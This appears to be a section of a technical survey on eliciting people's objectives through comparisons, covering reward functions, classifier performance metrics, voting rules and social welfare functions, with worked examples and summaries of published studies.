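Regan and Boutilier tested simpler questions than comparisons of whole reward functions. They asked whether the reward for one action in one situation was at least the midpoint of its current bounds. They chose which reward to ask about by multiplying the width of its bounds by how often it would be received under the recommended policy or under the rival policy that made the recommended one look worst. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this reduced the worst-case loss to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the initial uncertainty remained at that point, but most of it did not affect which policy was best. In a problem about allocating computing resources, they asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action.

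These answers also came from a simulation, and they contained no errors. The method treats every answer as a firm constraint, so a single mistake could permanently exclude the intended objective. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. They also considered asking people to compare policies directly, which would keep people from confusing the immediate reward of a situation with what it leads to later, but they judged these comparisons mentally demanding.

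The same reasoning suits public decisions in which a bad recommendation would do harm. Vayanos, Ye and McElfresh (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, apply it to an agency choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. Their method can choose all its questions in advance or adapt each to earlier answers, and it can either minimise worst-case regret or maximise worst-case utility. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) uses a worst-case method with paid online workers, who compared pairs of policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. The method allows for errors by setting a threshold on how inconsistent a person's answers may be, so one mistaken answer need not rule out her real preferences.

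### Choosing the environment

The designer's answers also depend on the environment in which she compares the candidates. With her original list of flights, Alice's best reward function revealed almost nothing about night flights. If the list had contained only a $7 overnight flight and a $9 daytime flight, both nonstop, her best reward function would have provided 0.30 bits, the same as her choice between the two poor ones. A well-chosen environment can therefore be as informative as well-chosen candidates. It can also reveal the weight of a feature that the original environment lacks, which new candidates cannot do. Mindermann and colleagues list the inability to learn such weights as a limitation of using a single training environment.

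Using several environments need not make the designer's task harder. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* proposes that people write a separate reward function for each environment, and compares this with the usual practice of tuning one function to work in all of them. Thirty online workers used sliders to set reward weights for a robot crossing five small grids, and 60 did the same for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Across the two tasks, separate design took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret in new environments, and people rated it much easier. The usual practice still led to higher regret when the researchers treated its single function as evidence of the intended objective, as they did with the separate functions, so this inference alone does not explain the difference.

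In follow-up studies with 80 people each, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two features, both approaches were easy, and with all five, each separate problem was about as hard as the joint one. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The researchers also showed participants the desired path and asked them to reproduce it, which is help that a real designer lacks. The study therefore measured how well people tune weights towards a known target, which is easier than deciding what the target should be.

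A real project may have thousands of possible environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) chooses among them by information gain. The designer writes a reward function, the robot proposes the environment where a revision would give it the most information, and the designer revises the function. In tests with simulated designers and a simulated car merging into another lane, this method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. It often selected environments that looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward function made the car crash. Crowded environments were less useful, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them.

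Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution then designed rewards for the same task. Regret couldn't be measured without a known intended objective, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. The environments chosen by information gain led to the fewest violations. In some of the environments that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the rules (in several, it narrowly avoided a collision), so a search for rule violations would have missed them.

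In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) selects one query for a whole batch of environments, and the designer answers it separately in each. In his simulated grid, a single query answered in ten environments was enough to identify the intended reward function. Queries about a single environment brought regret close to zero after about 50 answers but never identified the function completely. That number may be higher than a single environment requires, because Liampas saved computation by using a weaker way of selecting queries than the best that Mindermann and colleagues had found. The batch method also worked when new features appeared from batch to batch, which took about 40 answers. Asking for one overall answer per batch did not work, because a candidate could do well in some environments and badly in others, and the posterior never converged.

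### Asking about imagined outcomes

All these methods need a model of the environment to show what a candidate would do in it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, remove that requirement with their system, EARS. The designer says which of two imagined trajectories she prefers, each described only by its total for every feature. For example, in a pandemic, one trajectory might have a long, strict lockdown and few critical cases, while the other has looser rules and more cases. The two differ in at most two features, which the researchers expect will make them easier to compare. The designer never sees a reward function, and no agent has to optimise one before she can answer.

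Language models first draft the features and guess the range of each. The system then samples many hypothetical pairs and shows the designer the one on which the remaining reward functions disagree most. If it assumes the answers contain no errors, it looks for a pair that some feasible weights rank one way and others rank the opposite way, by as wide a margin as possible. If it assumes the answers are noisy, it compares the predictions of ten models. A pair that all ten predict to be a toss-up scores zero, as it would under information gain.

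Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two intended reward functions for each. They scored each learned reward function by how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the intended one, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With 2,000 noisy simulated preferences, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic task and 0.74 and 0.71 on insulin. A language model that wrote the reward function directly from a detailed description scored lower on all of these except the second insulin objective, where it scored 0.84. When EARS generated values for the simulator's raw variables instead of the drafted features, its insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

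EARS also needed far fewer preferences than a standard method that learns a reward function from preferences between real trajectories, and it usually matched or beat another method that only learns to rank trajectories. This comparison does not isolate the effect of imagining trajectories, because EARS also chose its pairs actively, while the other two methods received random pairs. EARS may also have benefited from its simulated judge, a model that the researchers had fitted to the 500 trajectories used for scoring. The other methods had an advantage too, since their trajectories came from agents trained on the intended reward.

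In every test, a formula or a language model gave the answers, and one designer could not be expected to provide 1,000 or 2,000 of them. Some imagined trajectories are also physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave it to a future user study to test whether people can judge them meaningfully.

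## How can comparing classifiers reveal how someone weighs their errors?

A doctor is choosing software that predicts which patients have cancer. She knows that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, since an untreated patient may die while a healthy patient who gets treated suffers side effects. She can't say how many times worse, but if she sees how often two programs make each mistake, she can say which she would rather use. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, use this case to introduce *metric elicitation*, which uses her comparisons to work out how she weighs the two errors.

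The software is a *classifier*, a rule that assigns each case to a class. A *performance metric* is a formula that scores classifiers, so it has the same role here as a reward function had for Alice. The classifier that scores highest on a metric is the behaviour that the metric induces.

### One number for the trade-off

Each patient falls into one of four groups. A *true positive* is a patient with cancer that the classifier detects, and a *false negative* is a patient with cancer that it misses. A *true negative* is a healthy patient the classifier labels as healthy, and a *false positive* is a healthy patient it labels as having cancer. The shares of patients in the four groups make up the *confusion matrix*. True positives and false negatives together make up everyone with cancer, so the share of true positives (TP) determines the share of false negatives. Likewise, the share of true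 negatives (TN) determines the share of false positives.

A *linear metric* gives each of the four outcomes a fixed value. It simplifies to

value = m₁ × TP + m₀ × TN + a constant,

where m₁ is how much better it is to find a cancer than to miss it, and m₀ is how much better it is to clear a healthy patient than to alarm them. As with reward functions, only the ratio of the weights matters, so Hiranandani and colleagues write them as cos θ and sin θ and look for the angle θ. For anyone who prefers correct diagnoses, θ lies between 0 and π/2 (about 1.571). If a missed cancer is as bad as three false alarms, θ is 0.322.

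TP and TN are shares of all patients. Doctors more often speak of the share of cancers found and the share of healthy patients cleared, and the same preferences give different weights on these two rates. If 1% of patients have cancer, weights of 3 to 1 on TP and TN are equivalent to weights of 1 to 33 on the rates. Anyone who shows a doctor one kind of figure but interprets her answers as if they concerned the other will badly misjudge how she weighs her errors.

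### Why each trade-off has one best classifier

We can plot every possible classifier as a point, with TP on one axis and TN on the other. The classifier that diagnoses cancer in everyone and the one that diagnoses it in no one are both extreme points. The set of achievable points is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because we can flip a weighted coin for each patient to choose which of two classifiers to use.

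Hiranandani and colleagues show that the set is *strictly* convex, with no straight stretches on its boundary, if patients' risks of cancer vary smoothly. A large group with exactly the same risk would create a straight stretch, where several classifiers tie for best. A gap in the range of risks would create a corner, where one classifier is best for many different trade-offs. Without such groups or gaps, each θ has exactly one best classifier, and no two values of θ share the same one.

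That classifier is easy to find once someone has estimated each patient's risk. It diagnoses cancer whenever the risk is at least m₀ / (m₁ + m₀). For a doctor who considers one missed cancer as bad as three false alarms, this threshold is 0.25. Preparing candidates takes far less work than in reinforcement learning because no agent has to plan.

Every classifier on this part of the boundary is therefore the right one for someone, but only one is right for this doctor. Her opinions of the others can still help the algorithm find it, because as θ increases from 0 to π/2, the value she places on the corresponding classifier rises to a single peak at her own θ and then falls.

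### The search, step by step

Each round divides a range for θ into quarters, which gives five angles including the two ends. The algorithm finds the best classifier for each angle, and the doctor compares each classifier with the next, so a round takes four comparisons. If her favourite is the first or second of the five, the algorithm keeps the lower half of the range. If it is the third, the algorithm keeps the middle half, and otherwise it keeps the upper half.

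Suppose a missed cancer is as bad to her as three false alarms, half of the patients have cancer, and the patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The algorithm comes from Hiranandani and colleagues, and the patients are an illustration. In the first round she sees these classifiers. The last column gives the total harm in units of one false alarm. Neither she nor the algorithm could calculate it.

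| θ | Risk threshold | Missed cancers per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.393 | 0.29 | 43 | 250 | 379 |
| 0.785 | 0.50 | 125 | 125 | 500 |
| 1.178 | 0.71 | 250 | 43 | 793 |
| 1.571 | 1 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 |

She prefers the second classifier to both of its neighbours, so the algorithm keeps the range from 0 to 0.785. The remaining rounds work the same way.

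| Round | Range of θ | Thresholds of the five classifiers | Her favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.571 | 0, 0.29, 0.50, 0.71, 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.785 | 0, 0.17, 0.29, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.196 to 0.589 | 0.17, 0.23, 0.29, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.196 to 0.393 | 0.166, 0.200, 0.233, 0.264, 0.293 | 0.264 |
| 5 | 0.295 to 0.393 | 0.233, 0.248, 0.264, 0.278, 0.293 | 0.248 |
| 6 | 0.295 to 0.344 | 0.233, 0.241, 0.248, 0.256, 0.264 | 0.248 |
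| 7 | 0.307 to 0.331 | 0.241, 0.244, 0.248, 0.252, 0.256 | 0.248 |

The seventh halving leaves a range from 0.313 to 0.325. This is narrower than 0.02, the precision that Hiranandani and colleagues used in their first simulations, so the algorithm stops. It returns the last middle angle, 0.319, which means that a missed cancer is as bad as 3.03 false alarms. The doctor has made 28 comparisons among 17 different classifiers, none of which was the best one for her.

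Halving the range again would take only four more comparisons, because the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can improve on this rate. The interval from 0 to π/2 contains about 79 stretches of width 0.02, and telling them apart takes at least seven yes-or-no answers. A method could still use fewer than 28 comparisons. If the doctor never errs, comparing the middle classifier with its two neighbours shows which half to keep, so 14 comparisons would be enough.

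The same precision in θ can give different precision in the cost ratio. Near a ratio of 3, the final range runs only from 2.97 to 3.09, but the lowest range of θ in which a seven-round search can end covers every ratio above about 81. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm would need more rounds.

### Wrong answers and limited data

Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the doctor may answer wrongly when two classifiers differ in value by less than some amount ε_Ω, and that she is otherwise always right. The error in the estimated weights is then at most

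√2 × ε + (2/k₀) × √(2 × k₁ × ε_Ω),

where k₀ and k₁ describe how many patients have risks close to her threshold. More questions reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. The second term contains a square root because value changes very slowly near the peak, so classifiers with clearly different thresholds can be almost equally good.

In the example, the total harm per 1,000 patients is 375 + 2,000 × (threshold − 0.25)². Suppose the doctor can't tell two classifiers apart when their total harm differs by less than the equivalent of three false alarms per 1,000 patients. Any threshold from 0.21 to 0.29 then looks as good to her as the best one, and those thresholds correspond to cost ratios from about 3.7 to 2.5. All twelve of her answers in the last three rounds would be guesses. In the final round she is supposed to prefer a threshold of 0.248 to one of 0.252, though their harm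 differs by less than one false alarm per 250,000 patients. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to how precisely a real doctor's trade-off can be learned.

These mistakes do little harm as long as the software is used for similar patients, but they would do more in a hospital where many patients have risks between 0.21 and 0.29. The noise model assumes that no one makes mistakes on easy comparisons. Such a mistake could do even more harm, because this search, like Regan and Boutilier's method, never reconsiders what an answer has ruled out.

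Limited data can make the search fail even when every answer is correct. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated 28 judges with different weights on two real datasets. At a precision of 0.02, the search missed the true weights in 79% of cases on a breast cancer dataset with 569 records, and in 57% on a dataset with 19,020 records. A small dataset allows only so many distinct confusion matrices, so the search got stuck at the nearest one available. When they allowed an error of 0.11, the failure rate fell to 7% on the breast cancer dataset and zero on the larger one, but with a different setting for the risk model, the search still failed in 43% of the breast cancer cases. An error of 0.11 is also large, since it could turn a true ratio of 3 between the two error weights into anything from 2.2 to 4.7.

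### Ratios, more classes and fairness

Some widely used metrics are ratios, such as the F₁ measure, which is 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). It ignores true negatives except through their effect on false positives. The same search finds the best classifier for such a metric, because the metric's value still has a single peak along the boundary. But the peak reveals only the trade-off at that point, and a linear metric could have the same peak.

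Hiranandani and colleagues therefore run a second search for the *worst* classifier, then look for a formula that fits both results, which requires no further questions. At a precision of 0.05, each search takes five rounds, so the two searches take 40 comparisons in total. A practical drawback of the second search is that the doctor must choose between classifiers that diagnose cancer in the patients least likely to have it. If she is known to use some version of the F-measure, the first search is enough.

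The recovered formula can look quite different from the true one. In one test on the larger dataset, the true metric had weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in its numerator, but the method returned 0.23 and 0.77. The two metrics still gave roughly proportional scores to the classifiers on the upper boundary. The recovered formula is therefore useful for choosing among good classifiers, but it is weak evidence about why the judge prefers them.

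With more than two classes, there are more errors to weigh. Three possible diagnoses allow six kinds of mistake, and ten allow 90. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, explains that the search for two classes does not extend directly to more, because the set of achievable confusion matrices has a different structure. If only the accuracy for each class matters, the method can learn one ratio of weights at a time by comparing classifiers that predict only two of the classes. A later section covers the thesis's preliminary study with real users.

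*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) reports that learning a linear metric for k classes takes on the order of k × log(1/ε) comparisons. Its method chooses classifiers from a sphere centred on random guessing, so the judge no longer sees only classifiers that are best under some weighting of errors.

Their main contribution is a method for *quadratic* metrics, which include squares and products of the rates. Someone who cares about fairness between groups of patients may need such a metric. If she penalises squared gaps in accuracy, one gap of ten percentage points is twice as bad as two gaps of five, whereas a penalty on the plain gaps would treat them equally. A quadratic metric is almost linear over a small enough region, so the method runs the linear search in several small regions and combines the slopes. It can learn the weights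 on accuracy, the weights on fairness and the trade-off between them.

The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of unknown coefficients, which is close to the best possible. Ten classes give 65 coefficients, before any are added for fairness. Working in small regions also means comparing classifiers that are nearly alike, which is when mistakes are most likely. The tests again used simulated judges.

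### What error rates leave out

These methods all assume that the judge cares only about the rates they include. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) argue that people also care about a classifier's running cost and speed. They add a weight for each such attribute and learn it with a separate search. At a precision of 0.001, this took 120 comparisons with two classes and two attributes, and 200 with three of each. The answers were simulated, and the method had to know in advance how much accuracy would be lost for each saving. It also requires each extra unit of a given attribute to have the same value. Bhateja and colleagues give the length of a chatbot's answer as a counterexample, since extra length helps at first but later makes the answer worse.

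The same requirement applies to the errors themselves. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that any metric which reduces a confusion matrix to one number must give some different matrices the same score. With a linear metric and a cost ratio of 3, the doctor must be indifferent between the current software and one that finds one more cancer for three more false alarms, whether the clinic now has ten false alarms a week or 500. She probably isn't indifferent if 500 false alarms already fill every biopsy appointment.

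Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) make a different criticism in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*: people without training in classification will struggle to compare tables of proportions, and the tables may not correspond to any realistic classifier. Their method shows people actual cases instead. It applies to classifiers that may return a shortlist, and it learns how much a correct shortlist is worth compared with a single correct answer.

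For example, one classifier might give a single correct answer in 80% of cases, while another does so in 65% and gives a correct shortlist of two in a further 20%. They are equally good if a correct pair is worth three quarters of a correct single answer, so the user's choice between them shows whether they value a pair at more or less than that. The algorithm picks real cases for which this break-even value is in the middle of the range still possible. In tests on six datasets it never needed more than 12 cases per question, although here too the user was simulated.

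When people see real cases, it is harder to assume that they care only about error rates. Lopes de Souza and colleagues note that if the correct answer is "car", a user may prefer a shortlist of three vehicles to one with only a car and an animal. They add that catastrophic errors would need their own values, which a single parameter cannot provide.

The doctor's case has the same difficulty. Suppose one classifier misses 40 slow-growing tumours per 1,000 patients and another misses 30 aggressive ones, with equally many false alarms. She may well prefer the first, but any metric that rewards finding more cancers would rank the second higher. If she sees only the error rates, she can't express this preference, and her answers depend on the mix of tumours she imagines.

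If she examines the classifiers themselves, the kind of tumour can affect her answers, but the search has no good way to detect this effect. Along the boundary, fewer missed cancers always come with more false alarms, so any single answer fits some value of θ, but several answers together might not fit any one value. This would happen, for instance, if she preferred both neighbours of a classifier to the classifier itself. The algorithm treats such a pattern as an effect of limited data, replaces it with a default order and continues the search.

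## How can comparisons reveal a preferred voting rule or welfare function?

A committee choosing a voting rule for its future decisions could start from *axioms*, general properties that some rules have and others lack, such as never electing an option when there is another that every voter prefers. Cailloux and Endriss (2014), in *Eliciting a Suitable Voting Rule via Examples*, point out that the axioms the committee likes may contradict one another or fit several rules, and that members may accept an axiom without realising what it implies. Cailloux and Endriss therefore ask the committee to judge small examples and infer the rule from its answers. They treat the committee as one person with one opinion (a later section covers members who disagree).

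As an illustration, suppose that three voters rank four options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 3 | C | B | D | A |

Three well-known rules give different results here. *Plurality* gives a point for each first place, so A wins. *Veto* elects the option with the fewest last places, which is B. *Borda* gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, so A and B tie with six points each.

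Cailloux and Endriss describe each option by the list of ranks that voters give it. For example, with three voters, A's list could be 1-1-4 and B's 2-2-2. The committee says which list should win, or that the two should tie. A committee that values consensus might choose 2-2-2, even though two of the three voters put A first. That choice rules out every voting rule that would rank 1-1-4 higher, and the committee can make it without comparing plurality with veto or knowing either name.

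Two assumptions settle many pairs before the questions begin. The committee treats voters alike, so 1-1-4 and 4-1-1 are equivalent. It also accepts the *Pareto principle*, by which one list beats another if it is at least as good in every position and better in at least one. C's ranks in ascending order are 1-3-4 and D's are 3-3-4, so A beats both, and the committee only has to choose between A and B.

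### Electing every possible winner

No committee could answer every remaining question, since ten voters and four options give 286 rank lists and more than 40,000 pairs of lists to compare. Cailloux and Endriss therefore use a *robust rule*, which elects every option that would win under at least one voting rule still consistent with the answers. The robust rule elects both A and B before the committee answers, and only B once the committee has chosen 2-2-2. If the answers are correct, the robust rule always elects the intended rule's winners, and further answers can only remove extra winners. This is cautious in the same way as minimax regret, but it doesn't measure how much worse an extra winner would be.

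Cailloux and Endriss prove that an option wins under the robust rule unless the answers, chained together, place another option in the same election above it. Applying the rule therefore doesn't require listing all the voting rules that remain. The committee's answer that 2-2-2 ranks above 1-1-4 also places 2-2-2 above 1-2-4, because 1-1-4 is better than 1-2-4 by the Pareto principle.

The method can approximate any voting rule that orders all rank lists from best to worst, with ties allowed, and elects the options whose lists come highest. This includes every *scoring rule*, which gives a fixed number of points for each place and adds them up. It also includes the Bucklin rule, which is not a scoring rule. Bucklin finds the smallest number k such that a majority of voters rank some option k-th or better, then elects whichever option the most voters rank that high. Suppose two voters give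 four options the ranks 1-3, 3-2, 2-4 and 4-1. Under Bucklin, 1-3 and 3-2 tie because both voters place each in their top three. A scoring rule could produce this tie only if first and second place earned the same points. But then 1-1 would tie with 2-2 in another election, where Bucklin elects only 1-1.

The class leaves out an important group of rules. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, as A does in the example. Cailloux and Endriss prove that no rule in their class always elects the Condorcet winner when there are four or more options and the number of voters is a multiple of three. The proof uses the lists 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, with the voters in a fixed order. Two of the three voters prefer each list to the next, and two prefer the third list to the first. For each of these pairs, there is an election in which the preferred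 list belongs to the Condorcet winner. A rule that always elected Condorcet winners would have to rank the first list above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, which no ordering can do. A committee that cares about head-to-head majorities cannot express that preference by comparing rank lists one pair at a time.

### Which lists to compare

Cailloux and Endriss tested four ways of choosing questions. The *optimistic* strategy counts how many other comparisons each of the two possible answers would settle, and picks the pair with the highest total. The *pessimistic* strategy uses only the smaller of the two counts. The *likelihood* strategy picks the two lists most likely to appear in the same election with both still possible winners. The fourth picks a pair at random.

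The table shows how many winners the robust rule returned per true winner after 99 questions, when the intended rule was Borda. A value of 1.0 means the robust rule returned almost no surplus winners.

| Voters | Options | Before any question | Random | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
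| 4 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Before the committee had answered any questions, the two starting assumptions already kept the surplus winners close to the true winner. With ten voters and four options, the surplus winners fell short by only 2.4 Borda points on average, out of a possible 30. The likelihood strategy then needed only 25 questions to bring the ratio down to 1.1. It did almost as well when the intended rule was a randomly generated ordering of rank lists, with ratios of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 after 99 questions.

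The optimistic strategy did worse than asking at random. Cailloux and Endriss attribute this to its assumption that both answers are equally likely. A question can score highly because one answer would settle a lot, even if the committee is very unlikely to give that answer. The likelihood strategy succeeds because it ignores uncertainty that would rarely change the outcome, as in the example of Alice's flights.

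In these tests, a program simulated a committee that never made mistakes or had trouble deciding. The researchers also treated all possible elections as equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A real committee would still need a long meeting to answer 99 questions.

The questions also treat the voters' rankings as fixed, but voters may change how they vote once they know the rule. Suppose the committee's answers lead to a scoring rule that gives 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 points. B wins the example election by 2.4 points to 2. If voter 1 dishonestly moves B from second place to last, A wins instead. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) covers a closely related class of rules, which score each option by how many voters put it in each place and then rank the options by score. It proves that every rule in this class that respects unanimous votes has an *incentive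 ratio*, a measure of how much a voter can gain by misreporting, of at least the number of options minus two.

The voters' preferences may also be unknown. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) covers the case where the committee's rule is fixed and each voter is asked for her favourite option, then her next favourite, and so on. Napolitano, Cailloux and Viappiani (2021) learn about the scoring rule and the votes together in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Scoring Rule and Agent Preferences for Robust Winner Determination*.

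### Learning from whole elections

A designer could also name the winners of complete elections that were not selected to be informative, such as past elections. *The learnability of voting rules* (Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues, 2009) studies this case. The elections are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the aim is to learn a rule that will usually pick the designer's winner in new elections from that distribution.

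If the designer has a scoring rule in mind, each answer gives a set of linear inequalities, because the winner must have at least as many points as every other option. In the example, if the designer names B as the winner, three second places must be worth more than two first places and a last place. A tie would not be enough, because Procaccia and colleagues break ties in favour of the option with more first places. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, second place must therefore be worth more than two thirds of a point. This excludes plurality, which gives second place 0 points, and Borda, which gives it exactly two thirds. A standard algorithm for linear inequalities then finds point values that fit all the answers.

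Assuming a scoring rule thus lets us infer more from the same judgment. If second place is worth more than two thirds of a point, two second places are worth more than one first place, so 2-2-4 must beat 1-4-4. Under Cailloux and Endriss's method, this doesn't follow from the committee's choice of 2-2-2 over 1-1-4, because some of the rules the method allows would rank 1-4-4 above 2-2-4.

The number of elections the designer must judge depends on how varied the class of rules is. Procaccia and colleagues measure this by fixing two possible winners for each election and finding the size of the largest set of elections for which every combination of those winners is produced by some rule in the class. For scoring rules with m options, they show that this number lies between m − 3 and m. With ten voters and four options, their general bound guarantees that about 1,600 elections are enough to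 find, with 95% confidence, a rule that agrees with the designer at least 90% of the time. In practice, far fewer may be enough, because the guarantee holds for any distribution of elections. But a designer who can't choose the questions may have to judge many more elections than one who can.

Procaccia and colleagues also consider *voting trees*, which work like knockout tournaments. Each match is a majority vote between two options, and an option may enter at several points. A tree that includes every option always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because that option wins all its matches. Trees can therefore express the aim that comparisons of rank lists cannot, but they can be much harder to learn, since the number of elections needed can grow exponentially with the number of options. For 42 options, the results imply that a method needs at least 650,000 elections to guarantee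 90% agreement with reasonable confidence.

If the tree has few entries, the number of elections is manageable, but finding a tree that fits them may still take too much computation. In tests with 32 options and 20 elections, Procaccia and colleagues found that fitting a tree was easy for chain-shaped trees and hard for balanced ones.

Procaccia and colleagues argue that a designer may be using a scoring rule without knowing its points. Scoring rules are exactly the rules that treat voters alike, treat options alike, and elect any option that wins in each of two separate groups of voters when the groups are combined. A designer whose judgments have these three properties is therefore using a scoring rule, whether she knows it or not. If her judgments lack any of these properties, the best scoring rule may be a poor substitute. For large elections, almost every conceivable voting rule agrees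 with any given scoring rule on at most slightly more than half of the possible elections. But nobody would propose most of these rules, and Procaccia and colleagues leave open whether the important ones can be approximated.

They also argue that a designer will rarely find it easier to state the properties she wants than to give examples, because there is no agreed language for describing those properties. Cailloux and Endriss (2016) try to supply such a language in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, using logic to turn general arguments for and against voting rules into concrete ones that people without mathematical training can follow. A committee might well want both examples and arguments, since an argument can show it why two of its answers conflict.

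### From ranks to utilities

A rank list leaves out how strongly people feel. Voter 3 ranks A last, but A may be almost as good for her as B, or far worse. A *social welfare function* accounts for these differences by combining individuals' utilities into one score for the group. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of officials who decided whether to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing them benefited medically vulnerable people but harmed students and parents. If the officials were acting in the public interest, they had some way of weighing these effects, even if they never wrote it down.

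Pardeshi and colleagues assume that it was a *power mean*:

M(u) = (w₁ × u₁^p + … + w_d × u_d^p)^(1/p)

Here d is the number of people, uᵢ is the utility of person i, which must be positive, and wᵢ is that person's weight, with the weights adding up to one. The power p determines how much the function favours people who are badly off. At p = 1, the function is the weighted average of utilities, or *utilitarian* welfare. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches zero it approaches the product of the terms uᵢ^wᵢ, which is *Nash* welfare. With equal weights, Nash welfare ranks policies by the product of everyone's utilities. The power mean approaches the utility of the worst-off person, or *egalitarian* welfare, as p falls towards minus infinity, and the utility of the best-off person as p rises towards infinity.

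The table gives the welfare of four pairs of utilities, with two people who count equally.

| Utilities | Egalitarian | p = −1 | Nash (p = 0) | Utilitarian (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (6, 2) | 2 | 3 | 3.46 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Pardeshi and colleagues justify the power mean by citing earlier results that only this family satisfies a set of reasonable axioms. One is scale invariance, which requires that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number not change any decision. But an official may reject an axiom without noticing, as the committee might. For example, if she wants as many people as possible to be above a minimum standard of living, no power mean describes her aim.

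### Finding p with two questions

Suppose an official compares policies that affect two people, who count equally, and makes no mistakes. She first chooses between (4, 1) and (2, 2), which tie at p = 0. If she chooses (4, 1), her p is positive. Suppose she chooses (2, 2), which means her p is negative.

The second question is whether she prefers (6, 2) or (3, 3), which tie at p = −1. If she chooses (6, 2), her p lies between −1 and 0. If she chooses (3, 3), it is below −1, and a third question could compare (35, 5) with (7, 7), which tie at p = −2. If she had chosen (4, 1) in the first question, the second could have compared (3, 1) with (2, 2), which tie at p = 1.

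The search works because the power mean of a fixed list of utilities never falls as p rises. For positive powers q < p, the function x^(p/q) curves upwards, so the average of u^p is at least (the average of u^q)^(p/q). Taking the p-th root of both sides shows that the mean with power p is at least as large as the mean with power q. Pardeshi and colleagues prove the result for all p and any weights.

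As p increases, the mean of unequal utilities such as (4, 1) rises steadily from the lowest utility to the highest, while the mean of (2, 2) is always 2. The two means are therefore equal at only one value of p, and the official's answer shows whether their own p is above or below that value.

Two unequal lists of utilities may tie at more than one value of p. With three people who count equally, (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7) tie at both p = 1 and p = 2, because the two lists have the same sum and the same sum of squares. An official who prefers (1, 5, 6) must have a p between 1 and 2. If she prefers (2, 3, 7), her p could be below 1 or above 2, and a search that keeps a single range of p can't use her answer. Asking her to compare each unequal list with an equal one avoids this problem.

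Very negative values of p are hard to tell apart. The welfare of (4, 1) is 1.07 at p = −10 and 1.04 at p = −20, so only a finely balanced question could distinguish two officials with these values of p. For the same reason, confusing them would rarely lead to a bad decision.

The result also depends on where the utility scale starts. If everyone's utility were one point higher, the first question would compare (5, 2) with (3, 3), which tie near p = −0.5 instead of p = 0. An official might choose the same policy under either scale, but her choice would imply a different range for p. Scale invariance doesn't help, because it covers only multiplication. Interpreting a learned p requires knowing what a utility of zero means and why one person's utility is comparable with another's.

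### How many comparisons are needed?

Past decisions rarely include such convenient pairs. Pardeshi and colleagues therefore ask how many randomly drawn comparisons are enough to predict the official's future choices to a given accuracy. The number grows in proportion to log d if the weights are known, for example because everyone counts equally, and in proportion to d × log d if the method must also learn the weights.

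The logarithm comes from counting ties. Two lists can tie at no more than about 2d values of p, so m comparisons divide the possible values of p into at most about 2dm ranges, and the official's answers are fixed within each range. Unrestricted answers could form 2^m patterns, which exceeds 2dm once m is larger than roughly log d. Beyond that point, the earlier answers start to limit the later ones.

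Going from 18 people to 100 million multiplies log d by about six and d × log d by more than 30 million. Assuming equal weights therefore saves many questions when the group is large, but it can misread an official who gives some people priority. Voting rules raise the same issue, and *Learning Importance of Preferences* (Zhu and Truszczynski, 2016) uses examples of correct decisions to learn how much each voter's ranking counts.

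Wrong answers increase the number of comparisons needed. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, regardless of the question, Pardeshi and colleagues' bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The factor is about 1.6 when 10% of answers are wrong, 4 when 25% are wrong, and 25 when 40% are wrong.

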